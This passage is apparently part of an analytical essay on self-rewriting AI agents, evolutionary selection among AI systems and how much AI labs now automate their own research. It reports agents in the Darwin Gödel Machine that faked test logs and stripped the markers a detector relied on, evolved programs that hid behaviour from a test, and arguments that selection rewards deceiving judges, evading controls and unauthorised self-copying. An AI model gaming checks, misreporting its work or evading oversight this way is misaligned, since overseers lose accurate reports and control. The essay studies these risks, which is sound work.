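| Mendel machine without comparisons between tasks | not tested | 79.7% |
| Mendel machine without comparisons between lineages | not tested | 74.6% |

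The Polyglot gains are hard to explain by selection alone. With 25 agents and 200 attempts, each agent had an average of only eight tests, so the scores were very noisy. If the edits had an average effect of zero and the 6.4-point spread that He estimated for the Darwin machine, four rounds of six edits, with each round building on the highest scorer, would add only about 11 points. The two systems gained 27 and 42 points. Either some edits had much larger effects than in He's logs, or the average edit was useful. Selection alone could explain the smaller gains on SWE-bench, which were 5 and 10 points.

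The advantage of comparison is less certain. When the Mendel machine made no comparisons between lineages, it scored below the Huxley machine, which makes no comparisons of either kind. That suggests results vary a good deal from run to run, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run few repeats. The Mendel machine's evolved scaffold did carry over to other benchmarks. On a sample of SWE-bench Pro, it raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, while the Huxley machine's scaffold lowered it to 13.3 per cent. None of these results shows whether the edits repaired the failures that prompted them.

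### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would measure how good the edits are before selection acts on them. Researchers could run a self-rewriting system several times with a current model and save its editors from the start and end of each run. Both sets would then modify the same agents. These should include both early and highly evolved agents, because He's results suggest that an editor does worse on agents unlike itself.

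For each edit, the researchers would pick one of the agent's failures at random. They would show the editor the record of that failure, the record of a different failure, or no record. They would count the edits that produced no working agent and test the agents produced by the rest on tasks not used in the original runs.

If late editors produced larger average gains than early editors when modifying the same agents, editing skill would have improved. If they only produced more agents that still ran, their edits would just be less likely to break an agent. An editor that uses evidence to choose its edits would repair a task more often after seeing the record of that task than after seeing the record of a different one. If selection explains why the best scores rose in the original runs, average gains should be near zero in every group.

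Detecting a 2-point difference between early and late editors would take many more edits than the existing studies have. If the standard deviation is still about 7.2 points, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 200 working children from each group. Testing 400 agents on 60 tasks would take 24,000 attempts. Ren and colleagues paid about $45 for 810 attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and at that rate the test would cost roughly $1,300.

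## What would selection favour among programs that install their own successors?

Selection would favour whatever keeps a version of a program running and gets it copied. That could be being useful to people, but it could also be only appearing useful, being hard to remove, or running on computers that someone else pays for. Which of these matters most depends largely on who controls the copying.

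In the experiments so far, researchers have controlled selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer program, for example, chose parents mainly by their test scores. Outside an experiment, selection can happen without anyone scoring the programs. If 1,000 copies of a version are running this week and 1,100 copies of it or its successors are running next week, it has grown by 10 per cent, whatever the reason. Biologists call this rate of multiplication fitness. A version can also do well just by lasting, for example because its owners find it too much trouble to replace.

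### How fast a small advantage spreads

The replicator equation describes how selection changes a population when copies are exact. Let xᵢ be version i's share of the population, fᵢ the number of copies that each member leaves in the next generation, and f̄ the average of that number over the whole population. Then:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) × fᵢ / f̄(t)

Suppose a new version leaves 1.01 copies for every one the old version leaves. The ratio of new to old then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For the new version to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, the ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01, or about 924 generations.

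| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | At one generation a day | At one every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 25 years | 128 days |
| 1% | 924 | 2.5 years | 13 days |
| 10% | 96 | 3 months | 32 hours |

*E. coli* takes about twenty minutes to divide in ideal conditions. That is plenty of time to copy a file but very little to redesign and test an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours.

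These figures assume that the new version is already established. A single copy with a 1 per cent advantage usually dies out by bad luck, and in the simplest biological models it has only about a 2 per cent chance of becoming established. A company that installs an update on a million phones avoids this risk.

### Copying errors and exact copies

Errors limit what selection can preserve. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a self-copying message can be before errors overwhelm it. Suppose the best version of a program has L instructions, each with a probability u of changing during copying, and leaves σ times as many offspring as its faulty copies do. A fraction (1 − u)ᴸ of its offspring are perfect, so it can hold its place only if:

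σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1, or roughly L < ln σ / u

The error threshold is the program length beyond which errors destroy good copies faster than selection can replace them. With one error per 1,000 instructions, it is about 693 instructions if the best version is twice as fit as its faulty copies. Two Tierra populations died out after their programs grew beyond that length, and this may be why, although the twofold advantage is only an assumption. If the best version is just 1 per cent fitter, the threshold falls to about 10 instructions.

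Copying errors also affect which designs win. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a formula for "survival of the flattest", in which a tolerant design beats a better but more fragile one. Suppose two designs each have two adjustable features, which copying errors shift. At its best, the fragile design is twice as fit as the tolerant one, but the tolerant design can withstand shifts ten times as large. If the typical error is as large as the fragile design can withstand, the fragile line multiplies by 0.76 per generation in the long run, while the tolerant line multiplies by 0.90.

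Computers can avoid this problem by comparing a copy with the original and copying it again if the two differ. This makes u practically zero, so length no longer matters. Anything new then has to come from a deliberate change.

Deliberate changes can fail too, as about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-edits on SWE-bench did. But if the system keeps the parent program, a failed edit wastes time and money without ending the lineage.

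### When programs design their successors

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible programs. Each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

In this model, selection favours the program whose lineage grows most in the long run, which may not be the fittest program today. Suppose program A triples its numbers once, and its descendants then only replace themselves. Program B only replaces itself at first, but its descendants' numbers then grow by 10 per cent per generation. B's lineage overtakes A's after 12 generations of that growth.

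Fitness doesn't have to rise, since each program could design a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and makes only exact copies of itself.

Under those conditions, locked copies, which have stopped rewriting themselves, eventually take over the population. Near the ceiling, a redesign can raise fitness only slightly and may lower it a lot, while a locked copy keeps the fitness it has. If fitness has no ceiling, new designs can keep overtaking the locked ones.

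Harris's programs don't interact, merge their code or respond to what others do, so the model leaves out most of what made Tierra interesting. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting what real systems will do.

### Selection on a faulty measure

Selection acts on the score a test gives, even when the score no longer reflects what the test's designers wanted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, agents sometimes invented the results of tools they had not used. Sakana AI describes one case in which an agent wrote a fake log of tests it had never run, then later read the log and concluded that its code had passed.

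The researchers asked the system to fix this problem and scored its attempts with a detector that relied on markers of tool use. Many of the changes reduced the invented results. But some agents removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, so the detector found nothing wrong. One of these agents got a perfect score. The researchers discovered this because the system kept a record of every change.

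Evolution can find such tricks without a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment that scored evolving programs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and its competitors.

Another anecdote comes from Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida. Ofria wanted to prevent programs from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each new mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. When Ofria made those inputs look like the ones in the main population, the programs evolved to use their speed-raising abilities only some of the time, which let them pass the test.

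People can also misjudge programs. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of a reward for real capability and a reward for deceiving the people who judge them. Suppose a program can earn at most 10 units for capability and 3 for deception. If the two evolve independently and the conditions for locking hold, the population's fitness approaches 13 units, with as much deception as possible.

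Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but Harris acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. An agent that sets its own reward has even more opportunity to exploit flaws, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists loopholes in self-defined rewards among the risks of such systems.

### Hendrycks's argument

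If selection can reward deception in a test, it might do the same in a market. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a system's own information spread at the expense of others, with or without any intention. The argument has six main premises:

1. **AI systems will vary.** Companies, armies and individuals will want different agents for different purposes.
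2. **New systems will resemble earlier ones.** Developers copy and modify existing systems, and even a system trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.
3. **Some will spread more than others.** Users will adopt, and developers will imitate, the systems that seem to work best.
4. **Competition will weaken human control.** Organisations that supervise their AI closely will lose ground to rivals that give it more freedom.
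5. **Selfish traits will help systems spread.** An agent that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an agent willing to break the law has more options than one that is not.
6. **The usual causes of altruism will not protect people.** Animals often help relatives or partners who can return the favour. AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to people, and highly capable ones might gain little from human help.

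Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of them if they become more intelligent than humans.

Programs that install their own successors probably meet the conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal success, but so do sheepdogs and passenger aircraft, so meeting them does not show that selection would favour selfish traits. Whether it would depends heavily on how often someone catches a selfish agent and what happens next. Suppose a law-breaking agent grows 2 per cent faster per generation than a law-abiding one. The advantage disappears if regulators have more than about a 2 per cent chance per generation of finding and deleting each copy.

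Hendrycks argues that companies and governments under competition may fail to impose those penalties. This is plausible, but it is a claim about institutions, and evolutionary theory cannot settle it.

### Breeding AI like farm animals

In the main reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet those conditions too, but breeders favoured gentle, obedient animals and often killed aggressive ones, so selection made many breeds less selfish.

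Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated when people decide which of them breed, and they go feral when they escape that control. By this standard, today's AI is domesticated. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not emerge from competition in the wild among varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish companies for crashes. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. But farmers bred animals and crops successfully for thousands of years without understanding genes, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

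Present AI development closely resembles domestication, but domestication does not guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and that an army could select the deadliest AI. Breeders can also select only for traits they can detect.

That limit is central to a dispute in 2026. In April the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry treated these as equivalent to the domesticated and feral states, and later argued that the danger was further off than the paper suggested.

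In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Even if a developer runs 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. With a million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 failures daily.

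Farm animals also differ from AI in the traits people select. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute whose researchers worked on the April paper, points out that farmers kept control of the animals they bred for milk or wool, but selecting AI for cognitive ability may erode people's control over it.

Selection can reward an AI for misleading its breeders even if it has no motive to do so. The agent that removed the markers did not need a wish to survive, because removing them raised its score. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, which makes the argument for such deception circular. Their objection is fair against stories that don't explain how an AI came to scheme, but it doesn't apply to misleading behaviour that needs no motive.

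Their stronger point is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Whether designers would notice depends on how good their tests are, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers did notice.

### Do copies vary enough?

Another reply is that copies of one model hardly differ, so selection has nothing to work on. The British statistician Ronald Fisher put this in mathematical form in 1930. When offspring inherit fitness exactly, the average changes in each generation by:

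change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

Selection does nothing to a million identical copies of a program, because the inherited variance among them is zero. Boudry and Friederich mention a similar case, most computer viruses, which multiply at different rates but have no source of new variation.

Exact copies of an agent don't vary, but agents with identical weights can still have different tools, memories and instructions, which they can pass on to their successors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that evolving prompts and agent designs can change behaviour even faster than earlier forms of adaptation. Each new model adds more variation. The changes don't have to be well aimed, since selection among undirected edits may explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress.

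Boudry and Friederich note that developers borrow ideas from one another all the time, so a useful trait can jump between lineages. If one company's agent gains a better search tool and every rival copies it within a month, the first agent's lineage gets little lasting advantage. Such copying weakens selection among whole agents, but it spreads the tool through the entire population. Selection may therefore act mainly on pieces of code and instructions, which can spread whether or not they help the agents that carry them.

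### Could a system stop its own evolution?

Exact copying might also let a system protect its goal. If Omohundro is right, a capable system will try to keep its goal unchanged when it improves itself. It could stop random drift by storing the goal in a file, keeping several backups and rejecting any successor whose file differed.

This is easy for a system that copies itself whole. It is much harder for one that redesigns itself, because an identical sentence can lead to different behaviour in a new network. "Keep the customers happy" might mean solving their problems to one model and flattering them to the next. The system therefore has to preserve how its successors interpret the goal, and small failures add up:

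| Chance that one redesign preserves the goal | After 100 redesigns | After 1,000 redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

A system could avoid this risk by never redesigning itself, but its rivals might then outgrow it. If it grew 1 per cent more slowly than they did, it would shrink from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in the same 924 generations. It can safely stop changing only if better designs are impossible, or if it can keep rivals from getting the resources they need.

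Boudry and Friederich think that superintelligent AI, even outside human control, would direct its own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection. That seems plausible for one system, or for several that can enforce an agreement. But if many independent systems each plan their own development, some plans will still lead to faster growth than others, so selection will continue between their lineages.

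### Four possible outcomes

Selection could lead to domestication, an arms race, parasitism or the lock-in of one design. The conditions for each are different:

| Outcome | What selection favours | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication | Traits that developers and customers want and can check | People control copying, detect harmful traits, and make those traits costly |
| Arms race | Better ways to evade controls or beat rivals, followed by better defences | Some copies survive each defence, their descendants inherit what saved them, and both sides keep changing |
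| Parasitism | Spreading at someone else's expense | Hosts are common, access is easy, and each infection starts at least one more before someone removes it |
| Lock-in | Exact copying of one successful design | Redesign brings no further advantage, or the leading system can block competitors |

An arms race can begin with a control that works almost perfectly. Suppose a clean-up program deletes 99.9 per cent of unauthorised copies of an agent, but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides better. If the variant starts as 1 copy in 10,000, it makes up about 5 per cent of the survivors after one clean-up. If the survivors multiply at equal rates, it makes up 96 per cent after a second. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, the April paper compares this with antibiotic resistance and warns that any imperfect control on AI reproduction will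 select for escape. The variant gains no advantage, however, from a control that deletes every copy or finds both kinds equally well.

A parasite could be something less than a complete agent, such as a paragraph in a shared document that leads any agent reading it to copy the paragraph into other documents. Like Tierra's parasites, which lacked their own copying routines, it would rely on its host to copy it. If each affected agent passes the paragraph to three others a day and people clean up an affected agent after an average of four hours, each case causes half a new case on average, and the outbreak dies out. If cleaning takes 16 hours, each case causes two more and the outbreak grows. Whole agents might also spread this way, since Müller and colleagues cite evaluations in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation.

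Lock-in could follow from any of the other outcomes. A company might keep copying one reliable model because testing a new one costs too much, or the winner of an arms race might prevent new competitors from appearing. New hardware or a new kind of task can end a lock-in that depends on a ceiling, by raising the ceiling and making redesign worthwhile again. If the lock-in depends on control of resources, it ends when that control is lost.

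A company might carefully breed its main model while unauthorised agents built on a stolen copy compete elsewhere. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) therefore calls for regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a particular deployment has become evolvable. Regulators could track how many unapproved copies are running, whether their number is growing, and whether their descendants inherit the changes that helped them spread.

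## How much of their own development do AI systems do now?

At the leading AI laboratories, models now write most of the new code and run many of the experiments. People still choose most of the research goals and decide when to release a new model. How much this has sped up progress is less clear. An outside assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had been before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

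### How much code AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include files generated by other programs. That figure covers production software, while the company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more by also counting scripts and experimental code.

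Other laboratories give similar figures but count slightly different things. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that AI generated about a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, half by late 2025 and 75 per cent by April 2026. Engineers review that code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote about as large a share of its code as Claude does at Anthropic. "Co-wrote" is a looser standard, since it could include a file in which the model supplied only a few lines.

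By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was calling the share of AI-written code "meaningless", because AI now influenced every part of the code. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that the company instead tracks how many code changes engineers submit and how many rollbacks they make to undo faulty changes. In the four weeks after Google gave its engineers a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, they submitted 30 per cent more code changes, and rollbacks fell by a third. These measures are better because they include some evidence of quality, but four weeks is a short time and other things may have changed too.

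### How much research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Anthropic placed its work on the scale by examining internal records, including Slack messages. The definitions and shares below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The AL3 share is the total for AL3 and above minus the AL4 share.

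| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than at AL3, or nothing | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | 64 to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

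Anthropic says Claude now leads 26 per cent of its AI R&D work, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" describes how Claude carries out a task, which a person may have chosen, and the figure doesn't measure how important the work was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries risk.

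OpenAI has not published an equivalent percentage. In September it announced an automated "research intern". The Los Angeles Times describes it as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That sounds close to AL4.

Anthropic's most striking example of AI-led research is an April 2026 project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measure how much a method closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If these scores were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that brought the strong model to 70 per cent would recover half the gap.

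Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23 per cent of the gap. A group of Claude agents then proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. In the example above, the researchers would have reached 64.6 per cent and the agents 79.4 per cent.

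The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, but they cost only $22.50 an hour. Anthropic lists more serious limits. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells. The agents could check their score repeatedly, so some of their gain may have been specific to the test. Even so, they designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond writing code to someone else's specifications.

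Claude is also very good at narrower experiments. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small neural network. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that Claude could make training a real model 52 times faster.

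Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It rated Mythos Preview's choice better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier.

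These were moments when the person had chosen badly, so an alternative had a good chance of being better. On 127 other occasions, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The trend is evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving, but the test does not show that it is better than a researcher's.

### Who approves a new version

Laboratories write, test and install both changes to ordinary code and whole new models, and AI has taken over much more of the work on code than of the work on new models.

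| Job | A change to code | A new model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Mostly AI, under an engineer's direction | AI writes much of the training code, and people set the direction |
| Testing | Automated tests and an AI reviewer, with engineers also reviewing | AI runs many of the experiments, and people decide which results to trust |
| Installing | Engineers remain responsible for what goes into production | The company reviews the model before staff use it and before release |

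AI systems are less reliable at testing code than at writing it. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website if it had read every past change to the company's codebase. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer would have been useful even though it would have missed most of them.

People also cannot check everything that agents do while they work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion made that month. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

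Approving a whole model is a more formal process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Although a model may have written much of the software used to produce its successor, it does not decide whether the successor replaces it.

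These reviews will protect people only if the reviewers can keep up. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If Claude writes code faster than engineers can read it, the company must wait for them, let them read less carefully or hand more of the reviewing to AI. In the last two cases, a person may still approve each change without understanding it, so the number of approvals would not measure how well people understand the code.

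### Why the share of code is a poor measure of progress

To know how much of a company's progress AI has caused, one would have to know what the company would have achieved without it. The share of the company's code that AI writes doesn't measure this. Compilers, for example, have long written almost all the machine code that computers run, but nobody credits them with most of the progress in software.

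AI can add code without replacing any that people write. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent was still 1.6 times the engineer's output in 2024. Some of that 20 per cent was automatically generated, and some was probably Claude's work that the company failed to track. But the calculation shows how Claude's share could reach 80 per cent even if people wrote as much code as before.

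Lines of code also differ in value. A one-line change to how a model learns may matter more than 10,000 lines for displaying results. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Some of the extra work is useful but would not otherwise have been worth anyone's time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says the work would not have happened without Claude, so the benefit was fewer errors rather than four years of an engineer's time saved. The number of fixes and the estimated years are poor measures of how much the work helped the next model.

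The slowest parts of a project limit the benefit of faster coding. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time between an idea and a result, and the rest is spent waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the whole project takes 65 per cent as long, so it is only about 1.5 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be less than 1.7 times faster.

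### Has progress sped up?

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a laboratory so far, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

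The public version relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its rough estimate as 80 per cent.

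By that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI would account for about 80% of the increase. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers rather than working alone. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also cited METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

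The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling would be a return to normal. On the other hand, the index includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot see. Excluding the newest of these models gave an acceleration of 1.7.

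Staff report much larger effects on their own work. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, employees who answered informal Slack polls put the figure at about 12 times for the newest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already cited research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

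Still, an employee could be 12 times as fast at some tasks while the company as a whole works only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if those tasks made up about 55 per cent of the work. The self-reports and METR's estimate are therefore compatible, but that doesn't make the self-reports accurate.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from October 2026, describes a quite different situation at Google DeepMind, where AI wrote most of the production code but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment. This is the most direct evidence that a company can have AI write most of its code and see no clear acceleration in capability.

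Weeks later, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is much less than full automation. The two statements could both be true if AI was contributing a lot but other kinds of progress were becoming harder, so that overall progress did not speed up. They are harder to reconcile in the case of Argon, unless AI helped the laboratory to use its extra resources well. The October account deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's contribution.

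Google's other leaders also use different words for what seems to be much the same situation. Co-founder Sergey Brin, talking about the start of the process, said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Pichai, talking about its completion, said the company was "pretty far from the end state".

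OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI's results improved much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

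The three laboratories therefore disagree about AI's share of the credit, but they are measuring different things. Anthropic's index scores finished models, while OpenAI's figure covers only one stage of training. AI may help more in later stages, where an agent can test an idea cheaply, than in pretraining, where a full test is very expensive. All the figures also depend on what the companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". McCandlish defended Anthropic's removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removals leave outsiders unable to check the 80 per cent estimate.

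### What the sceptics say

John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist who thinks a kind of recursive self-improvement began years ago, told the Associated Press that experiments in which AI models train and improve other AI systems had brought minor improvements rather than big creative leaps. AI's share of research has since risen from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, a large increase in how much AI does, and the weak-supervisor project went well beyond routine help. But neither shows that AI is making the creative leaps Thickstun meant. The design contributions OpenAI mentioned might show this if the company described them.

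Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues that a system needs a reliable way to check whether a proposed improvement is real, and that this is much easier in games, mathematics and coding than elsewhere, Business Standard reports. The laboratories' results fit his argument well. Claude's most impressive research results came from tasks with automatic scores, and METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. Claude's success rate on open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a copy of Claude judged which attempts had succeeded.

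Real-world use can also reveal faults that no test covered. Google's engineers still roll back changes that had passed review, and Anthropic's reviewer would have missed most of the bugs that disrupted its website. AI can help write a fix faster, but a company may not learn that one is needed until people use the product.

Training is another obstacle. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that self-improvement will be "lossy" because friction builds up as models become more complex and people struggle to manage them. Amazon's agents have automated training on a smaller scale, producing a 30-billion-weight model without human intervention. But training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and companies are unlikely to hand that budget to an AI system.

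The laboratories' figures for AI-written code and AI-led research are even less informative about hardware. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, has helped design chips and schedule work in data centres, but people define its problems and decide how to judge the results. A start-up called Ricursive Intelligence wants to cut the time needed to design a chip, now one to two years, to a few days. If it succeeds, a factory will still have to make the chip, and none of the laboratories' figures include that work.

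## How fast could self-writing systems outpace human developers?

If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, they could outpace human developers just by working faster and in larger numbers. Whether progress would then keep speeding up is much less certain, and depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how well extra research labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing. Some published estimates imply that progress would accelerate, and others that it would slow down.

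### Good, Vinge and Hall

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it told people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century.

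If a machine is better at design than the people who built it, there is good reason to expect it to make a first improvement. But this argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If every improvement were the same size but took twice as long as the last, progress would slow down even though each machine designed a better one.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected each generation to arrive sooner than the one before, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog experience without having a single human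 insight.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, took the sceptics more seriously. Programs such as EURISKO had improved themselves for a while and then stalled, and many researchers had concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a fallacy. Chimpanzees also learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI. Hall answered that science as a whole shows no sign of such a limit, even though individual scientists grow old and set in their ways. He concluded that self-improvement could continue without limit only once AI systems reached the level of research scientists and formed a community. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than Vinge did.

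Hall also wrongly predicted that AI systems would reach human level as secretaries and truck drivers before they did as programmers. His point about communities has held up better. The Claude agents that shared their findings in Anthropic's weak-supervisor project were a small research community of this kind.

### Speed, copies and better successors

These arguments combine the claims that machines work faster than people, that people can copy the machines, and that each version improves the next. Each claim needs separate evidence.

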